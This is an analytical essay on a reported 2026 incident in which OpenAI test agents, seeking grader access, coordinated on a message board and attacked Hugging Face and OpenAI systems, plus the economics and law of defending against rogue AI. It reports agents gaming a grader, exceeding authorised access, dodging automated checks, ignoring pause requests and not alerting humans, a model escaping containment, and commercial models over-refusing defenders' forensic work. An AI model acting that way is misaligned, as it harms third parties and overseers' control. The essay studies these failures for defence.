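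The defense was less decisive than the dates suggest. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators' AI analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out only the remaining agents on July 13, and it is unclear how it would have fared against all 700. The attack also ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend delayed its response.

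Other people's carelessness made the attack easier. The agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and they launched much of the attack from an unprotected application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents did not breach Modal's own platform, and they lost access to the application after Hugging Face contacted Modal. The owners of the credentials and the application presumably did not know they were involved. They were weak links in Hirshleifer's sense, and most of the harm fell on Hugging Face rather than on them.

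### The models that refused to help

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial American models, sending them large amounts of the attackers' commands and code. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they "refused a large part of that work".

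Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to finish an analysis in hours that would usually have taken days. It ran the model on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the attack records did not leave the company.

The refusals probably did little harm in this case. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the intrusion, but Hugging Face mentions the model only in describing its analysis, which came after other tools had detected the attack. A company without the machines or staff to run a large model would have been worse off.

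Anthropic was not free-riding, since its filters applied a general rule and people there may not have known that Hugging Face was asking. But a provider's incentives push it toward rules that are too strict. Suppose that 95 of every 100 requests like Hugging Face's come from defenders and 5 from attackers. Helping a defender is worth 10 to the world, of which the provider gets 1 in fees and goodwill. Helping an attacker does 40 in damage, and the provider is held responsible for all of it. Helping with all 100 requests would then leave the world better off by 750 but the provider worse off by 105.

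| Share of requests from attackers | Provider's gain from answering all 100 | World's gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −105 | 750 |
| 1% | 59 | 950 |

In the first row, the provider refuses everyone, although the world would be much better off if it answered. In the second, the provider has checked who its customers are, and its interests match the world's. These checks take time, so they need to happen before an attack. Project Glasswing had already shown that a developer could pick out trusted defenders in advance.

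Hugging Face similarly advised defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models. A drawback of open-weight models is that attackers can download them too, and Hugging Face thought at the time that its attacker might be using one. The agents were actually running on OpenAI's models. Some safeguards had been switched off to let OpenAI measure the models' full abilities, so for a few days the agents had fewer restrictions than the company trying to investigate them.

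GLM-5.2 was a best-shot good because Hugging Face needed only one capable model that it could use freely, and Z.ai had already released one for its own reasons. This supports the optimistic argument, since a defender turned away by one developer could go to another. It also meant that an American company relied on a Chinese developer's generosity or business strategy to defend itself against American AI.

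### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI was in the best position to stop the agents, and it missed at least three chances. In late May, one team noticed the agents' message board but did not convey its importance to the people who later handled the security response. On June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to the test and saw that agents were using a shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI then discovered that someone had gained administrator access to the service. It repaired the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests two days later, when the leaders responsible still did not know about the message board.

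This looks more like a failure to pass on information than like free-riding. Each time, somebody at OpenAI had seen part of the problem, and the company could not have expected anyone else to deal with agents that were attacking its own systems. The incentives of the people on call may have mattered too. Stopping the test would have had an immediate and visible downside, while the harm from letting it run was uncertain and, as it turned out, fell partly on another company.

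OpenAI also had automated monitors that would probably have detected the attack. They read the written reasoning of models in many training runs and of most of the company's internal coding agents, but OpenAI did not use them in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they had the instructions and software setup that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI had thus protected its commercial products better than its experiments. Customers pay for safe products, but nobody outside the company was paying it to contain its tests. Some of the gap was deliberate, since a test of what models can do needs fewer restrictions, but this does not justify leaving out monitoring.

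The alert on July 19 came only because the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. OpenAI had written to Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

Each company held part of the evidence. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The companies hadn't compared these clues because they had no routine for doing so, not because either was withholding them to save money or avoid blame. A shared system for matching server names and stolen credentials might have linked the two cases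 sooner.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public the next day. OpenAI took at least 29 days to warn Australia about the Medicare breach. One likely reason is that Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and told the police, so OpenAI could not expect its role to stay secret. The attack on Hugging Face was also much more serious. It is unclear what the government contributed, because the FBI declined to answer Forlini's questions.

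### Twelve hundred witnesses

According to the optimistic argument, AI systems will keep each other in check. The agents on the message board were best placed to see the attack, and any of them could have reported it by email, since they had internet access.

The investigators used an AI classifier to search about 1,300 long transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. The search found three to six real cases, and none of those agents alerted one. Cotra, one of the investigators, puts the number at half a dozen in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not part of their task. Others saw no user to tell and did not look for another way to report. A few posted their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. The result resembles the diffusion of responsibility in experiments with teams of agents.

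If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.5% chance of alerting someone, the probability of at least one alert would have been 1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰, or 99.8%, so chance alone can't explain why none did. Large groups of people reliably produced a volunteer in the volunteer's dilemma experiments because people differ. But about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single model, with similar instructions and problems. Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, compares them to one person. A thousand copies of one model may add little more protection than one copy.

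These agents were not a random sample of the tens of thousands OpenAI had started. Most never found the message board, and those that did had usually been looking for a way to cheat, so other agents might have been more willing to report them.

A few agents refused to take part. One described the attack as malicious and decided to avoid it. OpenAI quotes others that called it unethical, and reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. But refusing to join protected nobody while hundreds of others carried on. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack joined in.

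### How the attackers avoided free-riding

The attacking agents also faced a collective action problem. An agent could have kept a useful discovery to itself, or done nothing and used what the others found. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. Agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, took on work that others assigned them, and handed over their notes when their time was running out.

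Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks. Finding out how the grader worked sometimes required an agent to run an experiment that could ruin its own attempt, and only the others would learn the result. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little time left and pressured those who hesitated. One told a reluctant volunteer that the information would save hundreds of others.

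Many volunteers had little to lose, because they believed that they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer in a way the grader would not accept. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would destroy that chance but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The group gains three passes on average and loses 0.02. A selfish agent would still refuse, but it would give up very little by agreeing. When they had more to lose, some agents refused. The agent that invented one type of experiment cancelled its own version at the last minute, after judging that the group already had good enough evidence and that the risk to its task was more than 10%.

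Self-interest also explains much of the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators used an AI system to sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, which could have helped with their own tasks, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not check these results in detail, but if they are roughly right, most agents had a private reason to contribute, much as Lithuania has a private reason to maintain an army.

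The agents had other advantages that defenders lack. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents. Every agent on the board could see which others were contributing, and a few coordinators divided up the work. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. No agent had to consult a lawyer or protect a trade secret. The agents still got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and duplicated work, but they were sharing discoveries within hours, even though their group had formed by accident. Two companies with good reason to cooperate didn't realize until a week after the attack that they were both investigating it.

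### The Open Secure AI Alliance

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyberdefenses. Varian's model gives some support to the request for computing power, because it implies that a court should charge the party that could have prevented a loss most cheaply, and that party was clearly OpenAI.

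OpenAI took longer to release the details than many people wanted. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI said in July that it would publish a full report but gave no date. It released some information in the following weeks and the full report on August 26. The delay mattered to other developers because their agents had also set up unauthorized message boards.

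The outside investigation was useful but limited. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed with the investigators on the questions they would answer, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They acknowledge that, while writing and editing, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions, but the public depended on OpenAI's willingness to be examined.

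The main collective response was the Open Secure AI Alliance, which launched in late July. Its founding statement uses the refusals to argue that defenders need open models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. The partners listed in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* include NVIDIA, Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Dell, IBM and Hugging Face. TechRadar's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are missing.

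NVIDIA, Dell and Hugging Face all gain if customers stop renting closed models from the companies absent from the alliance. NVIDIA sells the chips that companies need to run their own models, Dell sells the servers, and Hugging Face hosts open models. This makes the alliance easy to criticize as a sales campaign, but it doesn't make their argument wrong, since Hugging Face did need a model it could run itself. In the terms used for military alliances, open defensive tools are a joint product, and firms that profit from them have a reason to keep funding them. But the same motive would lead these firms to neglect work that doesn't bring in sales, such as getting careless users to protect their credentials, and to play down the help that open models give attackers.

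The alliance is also poorly placed to fix the refusals themselves. Vetted defenders could have used the closed models if the developers had arranged it, but that takes the cooperation of companies that did not join. An earlier group, the Coalition for Secure AI, did include both sides. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its members, along with NVIDIA and Google. The coalition did not prevent the refusals two years later, so impressive members are weak evidence that a group will help in an emergency. Hugging Face could already download GLM-5.2 before the alliance existed. To improve on that, the alliance would have to supply something new, such as tested tools that a hospital or a small bank could run, and keep them up to date after the publicity fades.

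### An unusually easy opponent

This was one attack, and the harm was limited. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no evidence that they tried to take over anything beyond the computers that seemed useful for that. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to a cloud service, they ran it as a simulation. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed.

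The agents also made little effort to hide from people. The investigators found that they often tried to get around automated security checks but rarely thought about human observers. Cotra thinks this may have been particular to this situation, since the same models understand people well in conversation. The agents had read that an automated grader would check their work. If they had read that people would check it, they might have put as much effort into deceiving people. A rogue AI that put in that effort could stay hidden for much longer than these agents did.

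Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, with its own AI experts and the hardware to run a large model. It also knew it was under attack and had its own property at stake. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether companies would help when someone else is the target, which is when free-riding should be worst.

Both companies failed mostly because they didn't notice what was happening or didn't pass on what they knew. This is somewhat encouraging, because monitoring and communication are easier to improve than incentives. But the attack barely tested defenders' incentives. It was over before most other defenders had heard of it, so they never had to decide whether to spend money or shut down a service to help.

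The public reaction gives less reason for confidence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued soon afterwards that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and has since tightened its rules for pausing suspicious activity. But the part of the incident most relevant to a takeover has received the least outside scrutiny. Platformer notes that METR's investigation did not cover what the agents did inside OpenAI between July 13 and 19, and that OpenAI has explained little about it. Patel suspects that similar things may have happened at other developers without outsiders finding out. The public learned of this case because the agents broke into another company, which disclosed the attack.

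## Ways to commit defenders in advance

OpenAI and Hugging Face had never agreed on what either would do if an AI system got loose, so in July they improvised. Defenders could agree on some of this in advance, including who pays, who helps whom and what triggers a response. Countries, power companies and insurers have long made such commitments, with very uneven results.

### Pledges that bind only if others join

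An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others make the same pledge. It addresses the doubt that ruined cooperation in Weber's large groups, because nobody who signs can end up contributing alone. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target by the deadline. Roughly two in five projects reach their target.

The detection program costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of 20 defenders. A contract could commit each signer to pay 0.50, but only if all 20 sign. Nobody could then free-ride, because one refusal would cancel the program for everyone. If the other 19 sign, a defender gains 2.50 by signing and nothing by refusing.

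If somebody else is going to refuse, though, signing gains a defender nothing, and it may not bother. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in 1998, which he called a dominant assurance contract. An organizer promises to pay the signers a bonus if the pledge fails. Here is a defender's gain with a bonus of 0.10:

| What the other 19 do | Refuse | Sign without a bonus | Sign with a bonus |
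| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them sign | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| At least one refuses | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

With the bonus, signing is better whatever the others do, so all 20 should sign and the organizer should never have to pay. The organizer risks at most 1.90, the total bonus for 19 signers. The bonus has to stay below 2.50, or the signers would prefer failure. In laboratory experiments by Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, groups funded their projects more often when contributors would receive a bonus if the project fell short.

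A contract that takes effect only if every defender signs can easily fail. If each of 20 defenders independently has a 95% chance of signing, perhaps because some boards are slow and others don't believe the danger is real, the chance that all 20 sign is only 36%. Requiring 18 signatures raises the contract's chance of taking effect to 92%, but lets two defenders benefit from the program without joining.

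Suppose the signers split the cost equally and each of the other 19 defenders has a 95% chance of signing. If the remaining defender signs, it has an 18% chance of being the deciding signer, which would gain it 2.44, and a 75% chance of paying about 0.51 for a program that would have gone ahead anyway. On average, signing gains it only about 0.05. If the others were each 97% likely to sign, it would do better to stay out, because its signature would be less likely to decide the outcome.

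Many treaties are assurance contracts. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed 55 countries that together produced 55% of the world's emissions to join before it could take effect, and it did so within a year of its adoption. The treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries. It opened for signature in 1996 and still has not taken effect, because the United States, China, India and several others on the list have not ratified it. Paris also asked less of its members, who set their own targets. An AI agreement that waits for every major power could easily be blocked in the same way as the test ban.

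A rich defender can help by making a matching pledge. If a government offered to cover 8 of the 10, any one defender could profitably supply the remaining 2, whereas without the offer it would take four defenders. The evidence from charities is encouraging but modest. Dean Karlan and John List sent letters to 50,000 past donors to an American nonprofit, and offering to match gifts raised the money received per letter by 19%. Offers to match gifts at two or three to one did no better than one-to-one offers.

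These contracts work well for money, which an organizer can collect or hold in escrow, but promises of action are harder to secure. A cloud company could pledge to cut off a rogue AI, then find reasons to keep serving it when the time comes.

### Promises to help an ally

Military alliances rest on promises of action, but NATO's treaty lets each ally decide what action to take. Article 5 treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all, and each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary". American senators in 1949 would not accept a treaty that could send the country to war without a vote in Congress. When NATO invoked Article 5 after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the allies sent radar planes to help patrol American skies, but an ally could have sent much less without breaking the treaty.

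Researchers disagree about how often allies keep their word. Alan Sabrosky found in 1980 that allies fought alongside each other in only 27% of the cases he studied. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, checked what each treaty required and in which circumstances, and found that allies kept their commitments in about 75% of cases between 1816 and 1944. Many allies that seemed to break their word had never promised to fight that enemy.

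*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the period to 2003 and found that states fulfilled about 50% of their alliance commitments in war. The rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. For defense pacts, it was 41%.

Most of the gap between 75% and 50% therefore comes from the years after 1945, and the rest probably from differences in data and counting. The later figure may understate how reliable alliances are, because wars are a biased sample of promises: attackers avoid countries whose allies will surely fight. Suppose there are 80 firm alliances, whose members would help 95% of the time, and 20 flimsy ones, whose members would help 20% of the time. If enemies attack 5% of the firm alliances and 40% of the flimsy ones, there are 12 wars, and allies help in 45% of them. Had enemies attacked at random, allies would have helped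 80% of the time. NATO and the Warsaw Pact were rarely tested after 1945, which may explain much of the drop.

This selection may work differently with a rogue AI. An AI that did not know or care about a pact would be as likely to test firm promises as weak ones, and the wartime record would then understate how reliable defenders are. But if the AI had studied its opponents, it would start with the company whose partners were least likely to help.

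In later work, Leeds found that countries were more likely to break a promise if their power or their political institutions had changed since they made it. The ranking of AI companies can change within months, so a pact between them would need frequent renewal.

The research also suggests writing down exactly what each party must do. A promise to isolate a named server within an hour of two members presenting evidence is easy to check, unlike a promise of "appropriate assistance", which can mean many things. Members would agree to fewer promises this specific, but those promises would be more useful.

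### Triggers that need no fresh decision

An automatic trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a response without a new decision. It leaves defenders less room to argue or wait for one another once a crisis starts. The World Bank's pandemic bonds are an example of an automatic trigger that worked badly.

The World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017. Investors earned high interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, some or all of their money would go to poor countries. For a coronavirus, at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, deaths had to reach set levels in more than one country, and cases had to still be growing. COVID-19 met the conditions in mid-April 2020, about 11 weeks after the WHO declared an international emergency. Around 150,000 people had died by then. The payout was about $196 million, shared among 64 countries. An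 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had killed more than 2,000 people without triggering a payout, because too few had died across the border. The bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

The strict conditions protected investors from paying for false alarms, and the bonds would have cost more without them. But they delayed the money until the outbreak was beyond doubt, when it could do the least good. A rogue AI whose copies doubled every ten days would multiply more than 300 times during a 12-week wait.

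Power grids have much better triggers. On August 9, 2019, two large British power stations failed almost simultaneously after a lightning strike, and the grid's frequency dropped from 50 hertz to 48.8. Relays automatically disconnected about a million customers, and the grid recovered. Nearly all of them had power again within an hour, although some trains were stuck for much longer because technicians had to restart them. The customers who lost power had not caused the failure, but the rule for disconnecting them was set in advance, so nobody had to argue that night about who should lose power.

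The relays work because each can independently measure frequency, a single number that is hard to dispute. Defenders against a rogue AI have no such convenient measure. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs are.

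OpenAI has adopted a rule for pausing its own tests and training, which it announced in August (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Automated monitors are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a run needs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

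Under the rule, staff who are unsure whether an alert is false must stop the test instead of letting it continue. After the alert on June 27, they would have had to show that it was false before continuing. But the people who decide this still work for OpenAI, and the test would still continue if they were wrongly confident that the alert was false.

A company that writes its own trigger will also tend to make it too lax. Suppose a pause would cause the company 1 unit of loss, while an escape would cause 10 units of loss to the company and 90 to everyone else. A pause is then worthwhile for the world if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1%, but worthwhile for the company only if that chance exceeds 10%. Unless outsiders help set the threshold, the gap between private and shared losses that causes free-riding can also weaken the rule meant to prevent it.

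A trigger also depends on the equipment it activates. On September 20, an internal research model at OpenAI escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the security upgrades OpenAI made after July had not been enough. On September 26, the company announced a pause in training its most advanced models, according to Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Shutdown mechanisms for AI need to be tested, just as grid operators have to test their relays.

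### Help arranged before the disaster

Mutual-aid agreements settle pay, insurance and professional licensing before an emergency, so that these don't stop willing defenders from helping. Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996 and all 50 US states have joined, the state that asks for help repays the state that sends it. The requesting state also recognizes the visiting responders' licenses and treats the responders as its own agents if somebody sues. After hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, states used the compact to send about 66,000 people. A state may keep back whatever it needs to protect itself, so the compact makes helping easier without creating a firm duty to help.

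American electricity companies have exchanged repair crews on similar terms for decades. Tens of thousands of workers went to the Northeast after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. In 2016 the industry added a program for lending experts to utilities after a cyberattack. Joining is voluntary, and the arrangement works largely because the same companies deal with each other repeatedly, so a utility that refuses to send help may later need it.

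Large cloud companies and AI developers are also few and will keep dealing with each other. But AI developers compete for customers, which neighboring utilities seldom do, and an engineer lent by one developer to another might see the borrower's most valuable secrets. Independent specialists would be easier to let in.

Sharing response teams also saves money, as long as few companies have emergencies at once. Suppose ten companies each have a 5% chance of needing a team in a given month, independently of the others. Two shared teams can then meet every request in 99% of months, and the companies save the cost of eight more. But if a rogue AI attacks all ten at once, two teams can help only two companies. Similarly, in the spring of 2020, states across the US needed ventilators and protective equipment in the same weeks and bid against each other for them. Mutual aid therefore looks most useful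 early, while a rogue AI is in only a few places.

### Legal duties and liability

The law can require defenders to help even if they would rather not. In most of the United States, a passerby has no general duty to rescue a stranger, but an international convention requires a ship's captain to help people in distress at sea. Obeying this duty can be expensive. In 2001 the Norwegian freighter *Tampa* rescued more than 400 people from a sinking boat, but Australia refused to let it land them, and the ship lost over a week. A legal duty to shut down a datacenter would meet less resistance if somebody else paid for the lost business.

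Liability works in advance because defenders fear having to pay. It is well suited to weakest-link tasks, which need a standard of care under Varian's model. A 1932 American case shows how courts can raise such a standard. Two tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm. Radios would have let them receive weather warnings, but few tug companies supplied them at the time. The court still held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent. A cloud company that failed to check its customers could likewise lose in court, even if its rivals had been equally lax.

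The threat of lawsuits weakens once the possible damage exceeds everything a company owns. If a rogue AI had used a hundred providers, it would also be hard to prove which of them caused the harm. And the fear of lawsuits can deter responders as well as careless companies.

American law on oil spills handles several of these difficulties together. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress required companies that move oil by sea to hold contracts with cleanup crews for a worst-case spill. A tax on oil pays into a fund for cleanup and damages. The law protects responders from most lawsuits, and a federal official directs the work. Under a similar law, an AI developer would have to hire responders and arrange access to the main cloud companies before training a dangerous model.

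The obvious weakness is that defenders may comply only on paper. BP had a response plan when its well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in 2010, but the plan discussed protecting walruses, which do not live there, and the oil flowed for 87 days.

### What the AI proposals would commit anyone to do

Most proposals for AI emergencies would improve preparation or give somebody the power to act. Very few would oblige anyone to respond.

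Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Developers would write procedures for escalating an incident and rehearse them regularly. None of this is binding, but automatic triggers and precise promises of help both need an agreed definition. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, which is a reason to set any threshold low.

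Emergency agreements between countries would go further. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Venice, urged countries to make emergency-preparedness agreements. Under these, national safety authorities would register models, report incidents, set tripwires and draw up contingency plans. If a tripwire committed several governments to a plan, crossing it would trigger their response automatically. The scientists' statement doesn't specify what one country would have to do for another, and NATO's members kept their discretion on the same point.

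Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who signed the Venice statement, had proposed a standing responder a year earlier. His *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) called for a network of nonprofit labs under international oversight to develop defenses against rogue AI, with several labs so that the failure or capture of one would not be fatal. Such labs could supply best-shot goods like a general method of detection. In 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit lab, LawZero, to build safer AI that could serve as a check on other systems. As a single charity, however, it has no duty to respond to an emergency and no authority over other organizations' servers.

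Deterrence assumes the opposite, that rivals will act out of self-interest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state racing to dominate through AI should expect other states to sabotage its project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and in the extreme by bombing datacenters. One reason they give is that a state that loses control of its AI in a hurried race endangers every other state. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

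The scheme suffers less from free-riding than the other proposals. A state that sabotages a rival's project protects the world from a possible rogue AI, but it also protects itself from domination by the rival, and that private benefit may be enough to make it act. However, the threat of sabotage is aimed at governments and is meant to work before a rogue AI exists, and it gives no state a duty to help once one has escaped.

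Critics doubt that threats of sabotage would prevent much. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states can't see a rival's progress clearly enough to know when the rival has crossed a line, and can't be sure that sabotage would set it back for long. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned that such threats could make war more likely. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear escalation ladders, openness about datacenters, and building datacenters far from cities. But they list defining thresholds and signaling intent among the hard problems, so the gap that RAND found in emergency planning exists here too.

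Congress is considering more direct powers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act came out the same day. The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with the original FRONTIER Act, using the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan for the latter.

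| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can order a shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Grounds | An incident such as a loss of control, outside structured testing | Imminent risk of a catastrophe with 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Models in internal use only | Apparently not covered | Covered |
| How long an order lasts | No limit stated | 45 days if provisional, 90 days if final, renewable on a fresh finding |
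| How a company can object | Petition to the same Secretary, then a federal appeals court | Hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, then the courts |
| Highest civil fine | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation |

The Kill Switch Act would also require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems. It would cover only companies that earned at least $500 million from a system in the previous year. At that threshold, the daily fine would be more than 14 times the company's daily revenue from the system, so a company would be unlikely to ignore an order. A capable AI might be harder to command than a company. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms.

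Both bills put the duty to respond on the developer. The Kill Switch Act lets the government give orders to the "covered entity at issue", and the FRONTIER Act lets it restrict a developer's own work on a model. Neither power would make a bank freeze an account or a foreign cloud company turn off a server. If a rogue AI has copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control, the developer may be unable to shut it down.

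Both bills also say that the Secretary "may" act, much as Article 5 leaves the choice to each ally. The firmest duty is in the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would still decide whether to act.

Probably neither bill would have stopped the July attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, and the Kill Switch Act excludes both. Lawyers could argue that agents roaming the internet were no longer in a structured test, because the bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. The FRONTIER Act covers internal models, but someone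 would have had to show a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI had also not noticed the attack, so nobody could have ordered the company to stop it.

The bills might also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could use only the Act's own procedure to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could challenge a Homeland Security order on that ground.

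As of early December 2026, neither has become law. The Kill Switch Act is still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants to pass it before the current Congress ends. Trahan has outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined the effort so far. In the Senate, John Kennedy has a separate kill-switch bill, which as of September had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but President Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if that happened (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

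In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge two newer bills to be stronger. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. The government's power to order emergency halts under the SAFE AI Act would take effect almost at once, but most of the act's other measures would start after 18 months. These bills are mainly about prevention, but the liability rule would also give developers a reason to prepare for failure.

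Britain has the broadest ambition. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in a November 30 speech, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure might help other countries respond sooner, but Burnham did not announce any promise by countries to help one another.

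The G20 is also a difficult place to get an advance commitment. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI at the 2025 summit, which Trump boycotted. Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand* notes that the United States had already rejected centralized international control of AI. The G20's latest text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with productivity and industrial growth.

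| Proposal | Main aim | Who would have to respond to a rogue AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND's recommendations | Preparation | Nobody |
| Emergency-preparedness agreements | Both prevention and response | Governments, if the contingency plans were binding |
| Bengio's network of labs | Response | The labs, if their founders gave them that duty |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Prevention | Nobody |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Response | The developer, if ordered |
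| FRONTIER Act | Mostly prevention | The developer, if ordered |
| Manchester Compact | Prevention | Nobody, as announced |

### Gaming, false alarms and power

People can plan around a trigger that everyone can see. China introduced one for its stock market on January 4, 2016. A 5% fall would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would end it for the day. The rule closed the market that day and again on January 7, within half an hour of the opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. Many observers thought the trigger had helped cause the crash it was meant to prevent, because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped.

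A rogue AI could act like those investors and move fast once it came near a threshold, or it could stay just below the threshold for as long as possible. It could also set off alarms on purpose, especially if every serious alert paused the AI systems that defenders used for monitoring. Keeping some of the criteria secret would help, and so would exempting defensive systems from the pause. But companies are less likely to trust a commitment if they can't see what would trigger it.

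Companies can also exploit these rules. An exemption for structured testing gives developers a reason to describe risky work as a test. Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer that reported a loss of control could prompt an order to shut down its main product, the danger Laseter raised in Buie-Moltz's article. The bill makes voluntary disclosure a factor in setting fines, but it doesn't compensate a company for revenue lost to a shutdown, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

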